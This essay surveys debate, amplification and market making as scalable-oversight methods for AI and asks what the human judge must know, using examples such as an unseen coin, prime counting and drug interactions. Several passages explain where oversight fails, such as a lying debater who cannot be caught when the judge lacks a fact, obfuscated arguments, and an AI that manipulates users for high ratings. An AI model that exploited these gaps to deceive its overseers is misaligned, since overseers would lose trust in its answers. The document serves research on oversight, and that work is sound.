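# What the human must know at the bottom of debate, amplification and market making

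## What do debate, amplification and market making ask of the human at the bottom?

Debate, amplification and market making are proposed methods for training AI systems to answer questions that people can neither answer nor reliably check on their own. The first two date from 2018 and the third from 2020. All three are forms of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks the supervisor could not do or check unaided. As Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) put it in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, such oversight has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed. In all three methods, AI systems do most of the intellectual work, but the training signal still comes from a person's comparatively small judgments.

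A training signal consists of examples or scores that mark some outputs as better than others. A computer can generate the signal when success can be checked mechanically, as in the board game Go. Otherwise, people usually supply it by demonstrating the task or rating the system's attempts. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call a task "beyond human scale" when a single person can neither perform it nor understand it well enough to judge someone else's performance. Their examples include economic policy and the security of a large computer network. People could wait some years to see how the economy does, but a system learns very slowly from feedback that arrives so late. The usual substitute is a short-term proxy, but optimising hard for a proxy can produce results nobody wanted. For instance, a system that maximises users'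 reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

AI agents that carry out whole projects have made this a practical problem. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that completes a quantitative social science research project. The agent makes many decisions that each have several plausible options. It also has to respect unwritten requirements, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then choosing to analyse the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the finished paper very hard to judge directly.

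### Why a direct verdict can fail

A person who cannot perform a task may still recognise success. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip. A viewer who could not control the robot can still tell a good backflip from a bad one. On harder tasks, the viewer cannot recognise success either, because the answer contains a flaw too subtle for them to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but the viewer may be unable to tell whether it is real. Someone then has to find the flaw in the criticism, and that reply may be flawed too.

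Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give four reasons why people's direct answers go wrong. First, people have cognitive and ethical biases. Second, they lack domain knowledge. Judging whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, for example, requires knowing both medicine and law, and some questions draw on more specialisms than any one person has. Third, they have limited cognitive capacity, and evaluating a chess position or designing a transit system can take more computation than they can manage. Fourth, what counts as correct may depend on the practice of a particular community, which an outsider cannot infer from general principles. A method that makes up for a lack of knowledge may not make up for a lack of reasoning capacity, or vice versa.

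Debate and amplification both use recursion, breaking a hard claim into easier claims, and those into others, until a person can settle a piece directly. In the research project that Li and colleagues describe, the hard claim might be that a certain statistical assumption is sound. If showing that most correct published papers support the assumption would be enough to establish it, then each subclaim is that a particular paper is correct and supports the assumption. A dispute over one paper can narrow further, to a single step in its analysis. The breakdown forms a tree with the original claim at the top.

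A *leaf judgment* is a judgment that the judge makes without breaking the question down further. The judge is the person, or the model standing in for a person, whose judgments the method ultimately relies on. How far a question must be broken down depends on the judge, since an econometrician can immediately settle a claim that a layperson would need broken down several more times. The term also covers a verdict that the judge gives after hearing arguments that aren't part of any such breakdown, as in market making.

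### The three methods on one question

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, which can be copies of one model, each state an answer. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. They then take turns making a limited number of short statements. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The human reads the question, the answers and the statements, then picks a winner. Training rewards each debater for winning, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

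In amplification, the human handles the same question by delegating parts of it. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, worked through the holiday example in an interview with Filan (2021). The human asks copies of a model subquestions (which climates do I like, how expensive are flights to different places, is my passport ready?) and composes an answer from the replies. Supervised learning then trains the model to predict that answer, without anyone scoring the holiday itself. A single copy can then give directly an answer that had taken the human and several copies, and the next round starts with these better copies.

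Hubinger (2020) proposed market making in *AI safety via market making*. Suppose the human is asked, "Should I go to Bali?" One model, the market maker, predicts how likely the human is to answer yes at the end of the process. Its first prediction might be 80 per cent. A second model, the adversary, then gives the argument that will move this prediction furthest. It might bring up the passport, and the prediction might fall to 30 per cent. It might then bring up expedited passport service, and the prediction would rise again. This continues until the predictions stop changing or the allotted steps run out. The human then reads all the arguments and reports a belief about the question. Training rewards the market maker for predicting that belief and the adversary for how far it shifted the predictions. Afterwards, the developers keep the market maker as a question-answering system and discard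 the adversary.

### What the human has to do

In **debate**, the human decides a disputed claim. Formally, the judge receives a question, two answers and a list of statements, and names the winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." In a well-played debate, this verdict depends on the last point still in dispute, because the debate stops at a statement the human can judge correctly. The debate has reached that point when the other debater sees no way to change the human's mind and resigns. The human's own confidence is an unreliable sign, since the judge may have thought Bali obviously right after the opening answers, having forgotten about the passport, and Alaska right after Alice's objection, not having heard of expedited service. The judge must also apply a rule that people find unnatural in conversation. If Alice drops Alaska halfway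 through and proposes Hawaii, she should lose, however attractive Hawaii may be, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska.

In recent theoretical work, Li and colleagues designed a protocol in which one debater splits a claim into subclaims. The other debater either objects that the split is too sensitive to small errors or selects one subclaim to contest. After a fixed number of rounds, the human evaluates only the subclaim that remains.

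In **amplification**, the human asks subquestions, combines the answers, and answers the smallest questions alone. Christiano and colleagues record each session as a sequence (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A), where Q is the original question, each Qᵢ is a subquestion the human asks, each Aᵢ is the model's reply, and A is the human's final answer.

Combining the model's replies requires value judgments. To compare two designs for a transit system, the human might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what risks each one carries. The human must still decide how much usefulness is worth how much money, and which risks a city should accept. Christiano and colleagues intend the model to learn these judgments from the way the human puts the answers together. The answers the human can give without help matter most at the start, because an untrained model replies at random and is no use yet. The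 model learns to copy those answers, the human uses the copies to answer slightly harder questions, and the range of questions widens from there.

In **market making**, the human reads arguments and then reports a belief. A model, called the market maker, forecasts what that final belief will be. The human does not forecast or trade, unlike people in an ordinary prediction market. For questions without a yes-or-no answer, the human writes a reply, and the market maker predicts a probability distribution over the replies the human might write.

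The name "market making" has since also been used for a setup with no human in it. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, had a language model give a judgment with a probability while a second instance of the same model argued for changing it. They stopped after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another, and then compared the first model's final judgment with the known answer from a benchmark. This tests whether argument improves a model's own answers. No person reads the arguments and forms a belief, so the results are only indirect evidence about what a person in that role would need to know.

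In both debate and market making, a person reads arguments and responds, but Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, distinguished the two tasks in a comment on *AI safety via market making*. A debate judge only needs to identify the better of two arguments, whereas a market-making judge has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments supplied. A person can sometimes do the first without being able to do the second. For example, a judge who would not have reached either side's answer alone may still see that one side's reply is plainly evasive.

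People don't have to make every judgment themselves. Irving and colleagues would train a model to predict the judge's verdicts and use it for most debates. Christiano and colleagues also train a model to predict which subquestions the human would ask and how they would combine the answers, and they update it as those answers improve. These models save time, but they learn by imitating human judgments. If people systematically get a kind of leaf judgment wrong because they lack some fact, a model that imitates them accurately will get it wrong too.

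### Every node or one path

The methods also differ in how many human judgments a single answer depends on. The idealised limit of amplification is a tree called HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "Humans Consulting HCH", in which each node is a human who can consult further copies of the tree. Hubinger (2020) notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that training would reach this limit only with unlimited data, model size and time. HCH trees are usually very large, but even one in which every question splits into five, four levels deep, has 625 leaves and 156 questions above them. All 781 nodes need human judgment. The people at the leaves answer directly, and the people above them choose subquestions and combine the replies.

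In practice, training never builds the full tree. Each round performs one step of decomposition, and the current model answers the subquestions in place of whole branches. Human judgment still shapes every node, because the model learned to answer by imitating earlier combinations of human and model.

Debate can confine human judgment to a single path. Barnes told Filan that amplification imitates all the parts of the tree, while in debate two models that already represent the tree follow one path down to something a human can check. In the five-way tree, the debaters would choose four branches and the human would judge one leaf. That judgment can count as evidence about the other 624 leaves because an opponent chose the path. If a capable opponent who wants to win searches the tree for a flaw and contests the leaf most likely to have one, and that leaf is sound, then the rest of the tree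 is probably sound too. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves but can see who won, and the winner is likely to be the stronger player.

Barnes pointed out that a transcript in which one side seems to win is evidence for that side's answer only if the other side raised the criticisms that mattered. If the opponent was weak, the judge has checked one leaf of the debate tree and has little basis for inferring that the whole answer is right.

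The difference shows up in experiments where people play every role. The person at each node of an amplification tree is supposed to lack the wider context, so, as Barnes observed, a tree with 30 nodes needs 30 people. A debate over the same tree needs two debaters and a judge. Market making in its basic form has no tree to traverse and needs one report from a human, who has to consider all the arguments at once.

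Bob's remark that expedited passport service takes two weeks could matter in any of the three methods. In debate, if Alice denies it, the judge has to decide whether it is true. In amplification, somebody near the bottom of the tree is asked how long a passport takes and must know the answer or look it up. In market making, the human reads the remark among the other arguments and has to decide whether to believe it.

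Research on scalable oversight has mostly assumed that AI systems' advantage over people will be in computation. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, think the advantage is likely to lie more in facts about the world that the systems have learned and people have not. An earlier OpenAI project, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, looked for ways for evaluators to get correct answers from experts without being experts themselves. But a non-expert may know a good deal about a subject or almost nothing. What must the human already know to settle a disputed claim correctly in debate, to divide a question and combine the answers to its parts in amplification, or to reach a true belief after reading the arguments in market making?

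## How does a missing fact differ from a missing step of reasoning?

Anyone who can multiply can confirm within seconds that 43 × 37 = 1591, since (40 + 3)(40 − 3) is 1600 − 9. The same person may need several minutes to find the prime factors of 1591. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, takes this example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker and argues that knowing something often means having a quick method for working it out. The person trying to factor 1591 has all the information they need, because the number and the rules of arithmetic settle the answer. Someone who doesn't know the result of their last blood test can't work it out, however long they think. The theory of debate began with judges whose reasoning is limited, and its standard model of a judge doesn't account for missing facts like the blood test result.

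### The judge as an algorithm

To study debate mathematically, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H: Q → {0, 1}, which takes a statement q and outputs 1 for true or 0 for false. H can be any algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For example, if H takes n² steps on an input of n symbols, it takes 10,000 steps on 100 symbols. Trying every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes 2ⁿ steps, which is about 10³⁰ when n is 100, and H can't use a method whose number of steps grows exponentially like this. The debaters have unlimited computation.

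This is a good model of limited reasoning. Without help, H can answer only questions for which a quick method exists. Given a witness x, which is a short piece of evidence, H can also check answers it could not have found. For example, a person given 43 and 37 can multiply them to confirm that they are factors of 1591. Alternating arguments from two debaters extend the range of questions much further, up to the complexity class PSPACE. In each case, H is limited by the number of steps it can take.

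H can still take far more steps than a person could. Aaronson points out that perfect play on an ordinary chessboard would take about 10⁶⁰ steps. Because the board has a fixed size, that number is a constant, and a constant counts as polynomial. The definition limits how fast the work grows as questions get longer, but it doesn't keep the work on any one question within what a person could do.

The model also assumes that the judge can read everything relevant. In complexity theory the correct answer depends only on the input, so two situations described by the same q must have the same answer. Irving and colleagues relax the assumption a little for inputs too large for a person to take in. If the question is whether a 10-gigapixel picture of the sky supports a theory in cosmology, the debaters can show the judge small parts of the picture, so the judge can see any part that matters as long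 as one debater points to it. They add a condition: "Debate only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie".

### A coin that nobody shows

Irving and colleagues support this condition with a single sentence, noting that two debaters cannot usefully argue over how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals it.

Alice says the coin landed heads and Bob says tails. Both of them have seen it, the judge has not, and each wants to win. Call the arguments Alice would use if the coin really showed heads her script, and the arguments Bob would use if it really showed tails his script. Suppose the coin shows heads. Alice follows her script honestly, and Bob, who has to lie, can follow his script word for word. Now suppose it shows tails. Bob is honest and follows his script, while Alice lies by following hers. The same two scripts meet in both worlds, so the judge reads the same transcript. (If the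 scripts involve random choices, each possible transcript has the same probability in both worlds.)

Let p be the probability that the judge says "heads" at the end. If the coin shows heads, the judge is wrong with probability 1 − p. If it shows tails, the judge is wrong with probability p. So

P(error if heads) + P(error if tails) = (1 − p) + p = 1.

In at least one of the two worlds, the judge is wrong at least half the time. Extra rounds don't change this, because they only make the scripts longer. A more intelligent judge doesn't change it either, because the argument holds however the judge gets from the transcript to the verdict. A judge who knows that the coin lands heads nine times in ten can be right 90 per cent of the time by always saying "heads". But the judge could have done that without any debate, and the two error probabilities, 0 for heads and 1 for tails, still add up to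 1.

Letting the debaters choose which answer to defend does not help either. A debater who says "heads" has the same chance of winning whether or not the coin shows heads, so training on the judge's verdicts does not favor true answers.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a general form of this result while studying how people and models evaluate AI systems. If an observer cannot tell two inputs apart, anything the observer computes from them must be the same for both. Mahran also shows that adding an observer helps only if the new one can tell apart two inputs that no existing observer can. A hundred judges who all read the same transcript therefore can't name the side of the coin any better than one judge can.

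The argument assumes that the liar can say everything an honest debater would say. It fails if the judge sees a photograph of the coin, or if the liar's story conflicts with something the judge already knows. A lie about a coin toss is easy to maintain because the toss has almost no connection to anything else. Many real facts are harder to lie about because they leave traces.

When a question depends on several facts, missing one can be as damaging as missing many. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe the world as a list of features, which the debaters know and the judge does not. Each debater can reveal N features, and the judge updates on them by the rules of probability without error. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the question is whether an odd number of the first K features are 1. A judge who has seen all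 but one of the K features still gives each answer a probability of exactly 1/2, because the last feature is equally likely to make the count odd or even. Unless one debater can reveal all K features alone, both debaters do best by answering "1/2", which is always wrong. The judge already draws every inference the evidence supports, so more computation would not help.

*Dealing With Logical Omniscience* describes the usual formal account of knowledge, in which a person knows whatever is true in every world they consider possible. It follows that they know every logical consequence of what they know, a property called logical omniscience. Real people lack this property, so the account describes them poorly, but the property provides a useful test. If a logically omniscient person with only the judge's information would know the answer, the judge has the relevant facts and is limited only in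 reasoning. If that information leaves worlds with different answers possible, the judge is missing a fact.

### Four things a judge may lack

The simplest case of a missing fact is a *contingent fact*, one that could have been otherwise, such as a patient's potassium level. Two patients can have identical notes and different levels. Computation can help narrow the range, as when a careful doctor reasons from other results, but if the notes still leave two values possible, only a measurement will decide between them.

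A *derivable fact*, such as a theorem, already follows from what the judge knows. *Two Puzzles About Computation* (2014) raises the question of what a computation adds, given that the program and the input already imply its result. One answer is that it makes implicit knowledge explicit. Aaronson calls this "people learning new things without leaving their armchairs". A judge with enough computation would not need to be told a derivable fact at all, although the amount required may be impossibly large. A hint can greatly reduce that amount. Most people find it hard to decide whether a large number is composite (has smaller factors), but anyone who notices that 432,150 ends in 0 can immediately see that it is composite.

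When the judge lacks a *concept*, computation can replace part of what is missing. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters agree that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree about whether the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that it must be. The judge checks the form of the inference and relies on the debaters' agreement for the premises. If the debaters dispute a premise, somebody has to supply definitions, and what a community means by a word is a contingent fact. Irving and colleagues also concede that people constantly reason with concepts they cannot formalise. A doctor's idea of a "frail" patient, for instance, may not reduce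 to rules that an outsider could apply mechanically.

The last case is a *skill learned from many examples*. In Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, the labellers are familiar with dogs but don't know the names of all the breeds. Showing them examples of the breeds is probably much easier than explaining the differences in words. If the labellers have a large set of labelled photographs, they can make up for the missing skill with extra work by studying them. Without the photographs, they can't work out which dogs people call huskies, however long they think.

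Barnes proposes turning such a skill into instructions that people can read. A model searches for instructions that fit the labelled examples and that people find plausible. If every husky in the photographs is standing on snow, the rule "many white pixels in the bottom half" fits the labels as well as "a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf", but people will find the second rule far more believable. The difficulty is that the instructions can be very long. A blind labeller working from text alone would need instructions for calculating edges and shapes pixel by pixel. Barnes told Filan that debate has a similar difficulty. If a debater says that a rule of thumb worked on all its training data, the judge can check this only by going through the data, which is impractical to do for every such claim.

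*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) develops protocols in which a verifier checks an untrusted learner's work using far fewer examples than the learner used. Computation doesn't replace the data entirely, so the verifier still needs some examples. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) describes an earlier protocol of this kind, in which estimating a model's error rate to within one percentage point takes on the order of 100 labelled examples that the learner has not seen.

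### Should debate theory start from learning?

In November 2026, Lechner and colleagues argued that "learning should be at the centre of any investigation into scalable oversight". They start from the extended Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), possibly a quantum one, can efficiently simulate any physically possible computer. If the thesis is right, even a very advanced AI system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of problems that complexity theorists regard as intractable. When AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve such a problem, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

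This is a good reason to doubt that real debaters will have the unlimited computing power the theory gives them, but a weaker reason to expect that computation will matter little. The thesis is a limit on what any machine can do, not a claim about the gap between a machine and a person. A machine can carry out billions of steps in the time its judge takes to carry out one, without solving an intractable problem.

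Lechner and colleagues then model debate as a learning process. In each round, a Proposer answers a yes-or-no question, a Responder argues against the answer, and a verifier representing the human gives a verdict based on the question and the transcript. The debaters see the verdicts but never the true answers. At the start they know only a set of possible verifiers that includes the real one, and they have to learn from the verdicts what the real verifier accepts. Lechner and colleagues measure success by how many wrong answers the Proposer gives.

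The debaters' rewards affect how many answers are wrong. When the Proposer gives a correct answer with an irrefutable argument, the Responder loses whatever it does. A Responder that never looks for flaws therefore does as well as a diligent one if its goal is to minimise its worst-case losses. Lechner and colleagues construct an example in which such a Responder can let a mistaken Proposer win every round, and on average at least a quarter of all answers are wrong. If the Responder's goal instead excludes the rounds it could not have won, the expected total number of wrong answers is at most 1.5, however many rounds there are. In a different example, opposing debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters are wrong at most once.

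For some sets of verifiers, cooperating debaters can learn after at most d wrong answers if all of the judge's verdicts are right. If k verdicts are wrong, the number of wrong answers can grow in proportion to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels directly, k wrong labels add about k mistakes, plus smaller terms.

In this model, the debaters do the learning. The verifier already gives the right verdict on a good enough debate, except in rounds where its verdict is corrupted. The true answer depends only on the question. The model therefore doesn't cover a judge who lacks facts, even though Lechner and colleagues expect AI to have its advantage in that case. To include the coin toss, they would have to write its result into the question. Their results are mainly about whether debaters can learn what a competent judge will accept.

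### How a fact can reach the judge

The most reliable way for the judge to get a missing fact is through evidence that cannot be faked. In a game that Irving and colleagues designed, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. Each debater can reveal one pixel, and the website running the game guarantees that the pixel is genuine. Outside such games, this kind of evidence can be expensive. Canetti and colleagues consider a researcher choosing between two models that predict how proteins interact. Testing one prediction may mean making the proteins, purifying them and imaging them with an electron microscope.

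*Concession by the opponent* takes much less work. In the photograph game, Alice can state the colour of a pixel. If she is lying, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so if he doesn't, the judge can assume she is telling the truth. Canetti and colleagues use the same idea on a larger scale. Two competing AI systems report many experimental results to the researcher, who accepts every value they agree on. If they disagree, the researcher tests one disputed value and from then on relies on the system that got it right.

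A concession is informative only because the opponent could have exposed a lie. If nobody can show the coin, Bob loses nothing by denying a true statement about it, so the judge can't expect him to concede and learns nothing from his denials. The opponent also has to know the truth. Two copies of one model may share a mistaken belief, and then the judge hears them agree on something false.

A judge can also consult a *trusted source*, such as a reference book or a laboratory. The theory of debate can represent this source as an oracle, a black box that answers queries in one step. Holland and colleagues note that an oracle may represent search results or sensor readings as well as human judgment. The judge no longer needs to know the fact, but does need to know that the source is reliable and covers the case. The judge must also be able to consult it directly, because a debater's account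 of the source's answer might be false.

That leaves *bare trust*, where the judge believes a debater because the debater said so. The coin argument applies fully here, because a liar can make the same statement just as confidently. A record of accuracy could give the judge a reason to trust the debater, but someone would have had to check the earlier statements in some other way.

In 2018, no AI system could out-reason people on most tasks, so Irving and colleagues proposed giving debaters information that the judge could not see. In their words, this replaces "thinks better" with "knows more". If the debaters can show the judge genuine pieces of that information, the experiment tests a missing fact that evidence can supply, but not a fact that the judge has no way to verify or a long chain of reasoning. Michael and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable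 Experts* (2023), where the debaters' main advantage over the judges was that they could read a source text.

### Ten medicines and two judges

A hypothetical case makes the contrast concrete. A patient takes ten medicines, and someone has to decide whether any two of them are dangerous together. Ten medicines make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. Suppose a pair is dangerous only if three facts all hold:

1. One of the medicines slows the breakdown of the other.
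2. The other medicine is toxic at the level it then reaches.
3. This patient's kidneys cannot clear the excess.

Three facts for each of 45 pairs make 135 leaf claims, each true or false. Suppose also that every safe pair fails on exactly one of its three facts. Real drug interactions are much less tidy, but this assumption means that no pair is obviously harmless. Someone who picks two of a safe pair's three facts at random and checks them will find both true one time in three.

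The number of facts to check depends on the conclusion. Showing that a pair is dangerous takes three facts, but showing that it is safe takes only one, because a single failed condition is enough. Showing that the whole list is safe takes at least 45 facts, one for each pair. Kovařík and Carey describe a similar imbalance for any claim that several things are all true. The debater defending such a claim must prove every part, while a dishonest opponent can avoid helping.

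The first judge is a hurried pharmacist, who can settle any of the 135 leaf claims correctly but has time for only three. Three checks are enough to examine one pair fully, or to clear at most three pairs if each check happens to land on the fact that fails. The pharmacist isn't missing any facts in the relevant sense, because each one is available on request and a free afternoon would be enough time to check them all. The algorithm H could easily make all 135 checks, so the pharmacist's limit is much tighter than the standard model's.

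The second judge is a logician with unlimited time, no knowledge of pharmacology and no way to look it up. The logician knows the rule about the three facts. Each pair has four possibilities, since either all three facts hold or only the first, second or third fails. The list therefore has 4⁴⁵ possible states, about 10²⁷, and in 3⁴⁵ of them no pair is dangerous. The logician can work through every state without finding out which is the patient's. The logician could answer at once if told which of the 135 leaf claims are true, but with only two debaters' assertions about a single pair, the logician is in the same position as the judge of the unseen coin.

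Even genuine evidence may not be enough for the logician. Suppose a debater produces an authentic laboratory report showing a creatinine level of 300 micromoles per litre. The pharmacist recognises this as a sign of poor kidney function, but the logician still needs someone to explain what creatinine is and what level is normal.

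## What must a debate judge know to settle a single claim?

A judge with time for only a few checks can get the right answer to a question that depends on a huge number of facts, if two capable debaters choose which fact to check. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of counting the prime numbers below 2ⁿ. A computer can quickly test whether any one number is prime, but there are 2ⁿ numbers to test, and even the fastest exact method they cite takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps, or about 10¹⁵ when n is 100.

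Suppose Alice claims in a debate that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are really six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She also states a count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to seven, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob contests it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. This continues until they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

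| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's split | True split | Bob contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

The judge divides 15 by 3, and Bob wins. If Alice had said six and counted honestly at every split, Bob would have ended at a number she had classified correctly, whichever halves he contested. The debate takes four splits for 16 numbers and only 100 splits for 2¹⁰⁰ numbers.

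The judge has to see that the two halves make up the whole range, add Alice's counts, and test whether one number is prime. The judge doesn't need to know the true count for any range, or anything about how primes are distributed. Bob needs to know much more, because he has to tell which half has the wrong count. If neither debater can tell, the debate runs into an obfuscated argument, which contains a false step that nobody can feasibly locate.

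### What the PSPACE result assumes

The method works for far more than primes. Let q be the question, x₀ Alice's opening statement, x₁ Bob's reply, and so on, with the polynomial-time algorithm H again standing in for the judge. Alice can win the debate if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

In words, Alice can choose an opening statement and then answer each of Bob's replies so that, whatever he says, H finally decides in her favour. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. By a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE has this form for some polynomial-time H and a polynomial number of statements, so perfect play in front of that H gives the right answer. Debate in this form can't go beyond PSPACE because, as Barnes and colleagues point out, a computer could work through every possible debate in turn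 using only enough memory for one transcript.

The theorem assumes a judge, H, suited to the problem. For counting primes, H contains a test for primality, and for Go, it contains the rules and the scoring. Because H already contains whatever the final check requires, the theorem doesn't show how much a person would have to know. A human judge's knowledge isn't chosen to fit the problem. Irving and colleagues infer that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit debate in practice, but they leave open whether people are above that threshold. More recent theory has the same gap. Li and colleagues, for instance, model the human who judges the last subclaim as an oracle and take its answers as given in their proofs.

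Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little a judge needs to read. In one of their protocols, Alice writes out an entire computation by listing the output of every gate in a logic circuit. Bob either accepts it or points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this comes to about log₂ s + 3 bits, or 43 bits for a trillion gates. The judge must also know how the circuit fits together and what each gate is supposed to do.

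Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a limit that matters more for a judge who lacks facts. If changing one bit of the input would change the correct answer, the debaters can produce one transcript that is valid for both inputs, as with the unseen coin. A judge who reads the whole transcript but never looks at that bit will be wrong about one of the inputs. So if the answer depends on every bit, the judge must be able to look at any of them, even though each debate requires only a few.

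For a human judge, looking at a bit of the input means checking a fact about the world. Debate can reduce the number of facts the judge has to check to one, but the judge must still be able to check any fact the dispute could end on, because nobody knows in advance which one it will be.

### Checking an inference without understanding the words

To test whether 15 is prime, the judge has to know what "prime" means. Irving and colleagues hope that a judge can sometimes settle a claim without knowing what every term in it means. In their example of a debate about a very long proof, Alice claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and Bob answers that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. The debate narrows to a single inference, such as one about a free functor, which the judge can check by its form alone: if G is the L of F, there is only one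 F, and an F has only one L, then there is only one G.

The judge relies on the debaters agreeing about the premises. Alice has little choice but to agree, because she opened by claiming that Lemma 23.8 was the *first* mistake and so can't keep rejecting earlier statements. Barnes and colleagues explicitly told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, and therefore to believe any claim that both debaters accepted. The assumption can be false in a particular debate, but if honesty beats every dishonest strategy under this rule, debaters do best by being honest.

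Even this judge has to understand the ordinary words in the argument, including "unique". Mathematicians who call a left adjoint unique mean that any two left adjoints of the same functor have the same structure, although they may be different objects. A debater could use the agreed statements to argue that there is literally only one free functor, and a judge looking only at the letters would agree. The other debater would have to object to the word, and the judge would then need to know how mathematicians use it. Irving and colleagues worry more generally that a debater might slip in a statement that looks logical but contains a hidden flaw.

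If Alice disputes a premise instead of the inference in a mathematical debate, Bob can derive the premise from earlier results, and those from still earlier ones, until the debate reaches the axioms and definitions. The judge can then look up Definition 17.6. Most subjects have no such starting point. If Alice denies that expedited passport service takes two weeks, Bob can cite a government web page, Alice can reply that the page is out of date, and Bob needs another fact to answer her. Each step replaces one contingent fact with another. The debate can settle the matter only by reaching something that the judge already knows, can observe, or can get from a trusted source.

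*The limits of AI safety via debate* imagines a judge from 1800 who must evaluate the statement "Today I played Fortnite", which refers to an online video game. A time traveller defends the statement against an equally knowledgeable opponent. The essay argues that it is hard even to begin persuading this judge, because the judge would find it almost impossible to verify the concepts involved, such as computers and the internet.

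Debate has a way of dealing with the concepts the judge lacks but not with the missing contingent fact, so it answers only part of this objection. The judge doesn't have to understand a computer, because the opponent must choose a particular claim about computers to contest. That claim might rest on a claim about electricity, and the dispute might narrow to whether two small balls charged from the same glass rod push each other apart, which a person in 1800 could test at home. But if the opponent accepts everything about computers and says only that the traveller didn't play today, no experiment can help, because nothing in 1800 bears any trace of what the traveller did that morning.

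### The pixel that nobody has to show

In the cat-or-dog game, by contrast, the judge can learn a contingent fact by seeing a genuine pixel of the hidden photograph. The debaters can also talk and draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Suppose the photograph shows a cat. Alice draws a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, can't admit that it is an eye, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The argument continues until they disagree about one pixel and Bob has run out of plausible explanations. Alice reveals the pixel and wins. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found lying extremely difficult, as long as the debaters knew how to play.

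A single pixel is enough because Bob can concede many claims at once. If Alice gives the colours of fifty pixels and Bob reveals none of them, he concedes all fifty, and the judge has a detailed description of the photograph without seeing any of it.

This depends on the pixel being genuine. If the debaters could choose what colour a revealed pixel appeared to be, Bob could show Alice's green pixel as brown, and the judge would be no better off than with the unseen coin. The evidence must also cover the points the debaters might dispute. If half of the photograph were damaged and nobody could reveal pixels there, Bob could claim anything about that half. Alice could still win by arguing from the other half if it showed enough of the animal.

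A genuine pixel is also useless to a judge who can't connect it to the question. Cats' eyes and grass can both be green, so a green pixel settles the dispute only because of what the debaters have already said about it. Kovařík and Carey describe three ways for a debater to get caught in such a game. A statement may contradict the debater's answer, contradict an earlier statement, or be specific enough for the judge to check. In their example, one debater says a brown patch is a dog's ear, and the other says it is the collar of a white cat. To decide between them, the judge has to know that a white pixel couldn't belong to a brown ear. The game is a mild test because most people know this kind of thing about animals. The judge lacks the photograph but has nearly all the other knowledge the debate requires.

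### Knowledge that has no short argument

Debaters can also know something without being able to explain it. Barnes and colleagues ran into this with a question about slinkies, the spring toys. Videos showed clearly what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a compelling explanation. The researchers decided that debate didn't have to work when a debater's whole case was "I don't know why this is the case but I have empirical evidence". They looked instead for questions that debaters could answer by understanding the physics.

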